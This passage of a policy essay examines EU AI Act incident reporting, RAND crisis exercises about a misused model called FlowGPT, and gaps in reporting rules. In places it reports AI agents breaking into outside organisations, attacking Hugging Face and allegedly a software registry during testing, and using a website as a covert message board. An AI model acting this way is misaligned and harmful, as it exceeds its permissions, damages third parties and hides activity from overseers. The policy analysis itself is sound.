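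If FlowGPT fell under these rules, its developer could no longer decide alone what to reveal. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The questions about monitoring come closest to what the ministers in the example need to know.

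Voluntary disclosure had already caused difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to the AI Office after their agents broke into outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The Act lets developers do the required testing themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, also calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions. The AI Office has begun to build its own expertise. According to the European Commission, it has appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing and contributed to an international test of AI agents that covered cybersecurity. However, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing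 of enforcement. A legal right to evaluate a model is of limited use in a crisis if the evaluation takes longer than ministers can wait.

The information also goes first to the AI Office in Brussels, but the officials in the exercises played national ministers. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the Act's requirement that developers report serious incidents to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". Unless the AI Office and national governments agree in advance how to pass on urgent reports, a cabinet could be waiting for information the AI Office already has.

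### Which incidents count as serious

The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on its consequences. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), it covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

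This definition may not help ministers recognise a crisis early. Thousands of small thefts could add up to a national crisis even if no single theft is serious enough to report, while one death could require a report without being a national crisis. Governments would still need their own threshold, based on the number of attacks and how fast it is growing.

OpenAI's record suggests that a developer may also interpret the duty narrowly. The company reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed in September that the agents had targeted the registry in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved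 public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. The company also did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board.

Neither omission necessarily broke the law, because the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. But if the developer alone decides what is serious, regulators may never see the evidence they need to check its judgement. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels could reveal information that a developer chooses not to report, as the independent researchers did with RubyGems.

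Models still being tested are another difficulty. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Office's authority. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but that developers may not have to report similar incidents in future. The exemption would not cover FlowGPT, which was already in public use, but it could prevent the AI Office from getting an early warning about FlowGPT's successor.

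US state laws have similar gaps. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve actual harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the law should not require developers to establish that an event was dangerous before reporting it, because the report should help the government find that out. They would require developers to report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even when nobody had been hurt. They also recommend periodic reports on unreleased models, and a brief initial notice when a full report would distract staff from containing an incident.

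A broader duty to report would produce more unimportant reports, which could overwhelm a small regulator much as AI-generated bug reports have overwhelmed software maintainers. Short initial notices would reduce this problem if the regulator could demand details about the few incidents that seemed important.

### Open weights and slow negotiations

No reporting duty solves the problem that the open-weight model creates in RAND's scenario. Even a recall order from the Commission would not reach copies that criminals had already downloaded, so regulators would have to act before the release.

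The EU's duties also do little to speed up negotiations with other countries. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries if they have confidentiality agreements. If they negotiate these agreements only after a crisis begins, they will repeat the delay the players encountered.

According to Uuk, Finland and Norway have led an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The US government opposes international regulation. For the body to help in an emergency, governments would also have to agree on who may contact whom and what each may disclose without further negotiation.

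### How much an exercise can prove

A table-top exercise can't estimate the probability of a crisis, because its designers decide that one will happen. RAND's exercises therefore don't show whether a real FlowGPT crisis is likely to happen next year or only once in a century. The players also didn't bear the consequences of their choices. A real minister might hesitate much longer before suspending a company that employs thousands of voters.

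The exercises' design also influenced the findings. RAND's scenario gave the government a financial stake in the developer and no trustworthy way to assess the model, so it is not surprising that the players worried about depending on the company. The exercises add some evidence that experienced officials in three countries could not easily find a way around that dependence. But all three sessions used the same scenario, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independently designed exercises would be.

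Findings about missing contacts or legal powers are easier to trust because officials can check them afterwards. If no participant knows who can order a model's suspension, the government's lawyers can check whether anyone has that authority. An exercise can reveal such a gap even if its scenario never happens.

Repeating an exercise helps separate the effects of the scenario from those of the particular players. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran another RAND scenario four times, with participants acting as senior US national security officials. RAND could go further by varying one fact between sessions. For example, it could give some groups an independent assessment of FlowGPT and others only the developer's, then compare what the groups decided and how quickly. This would test whether outside evaluation helps, which the European exercises could only suggest.

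The choice of scenario also limits what officials prepare for. RAND's players dealt with criminals misusing a model already public. About two weeks after RAND published its report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, which involved no criminal users. A plan based on suspending customers' accounts would not have stopped it. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a 2025 exercise by the think tank CIGI and the Canadian government, considers several scenarios, which reduces the risk of preparing for only one kind of crisis.

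Cyber Europe 2026, held on 10 and 11 June by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, simulated attacks on rail and shipping. About 5,000 people took part, including security specialists, policymakers and staff of EU institutions, according to Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks*. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* reports that participants had to share information and coordinate at technical, operational and political levels. They also had to follow the real procedure for requesting help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which helps respond to major incidents.

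This design is better for testing whether existing procedures work. If a request for help went to the wrong office, participants could find and correct the mistake before a real attack. RAND's smaller exercises are better for questions that no procedure covers, such as when a government should act against a model it has funded. Once officials agree on a procedure for suspending a model, they could test it in an exercise like Cyber Europe, with the AI Office and a developer acting under their real legal powers and duties.
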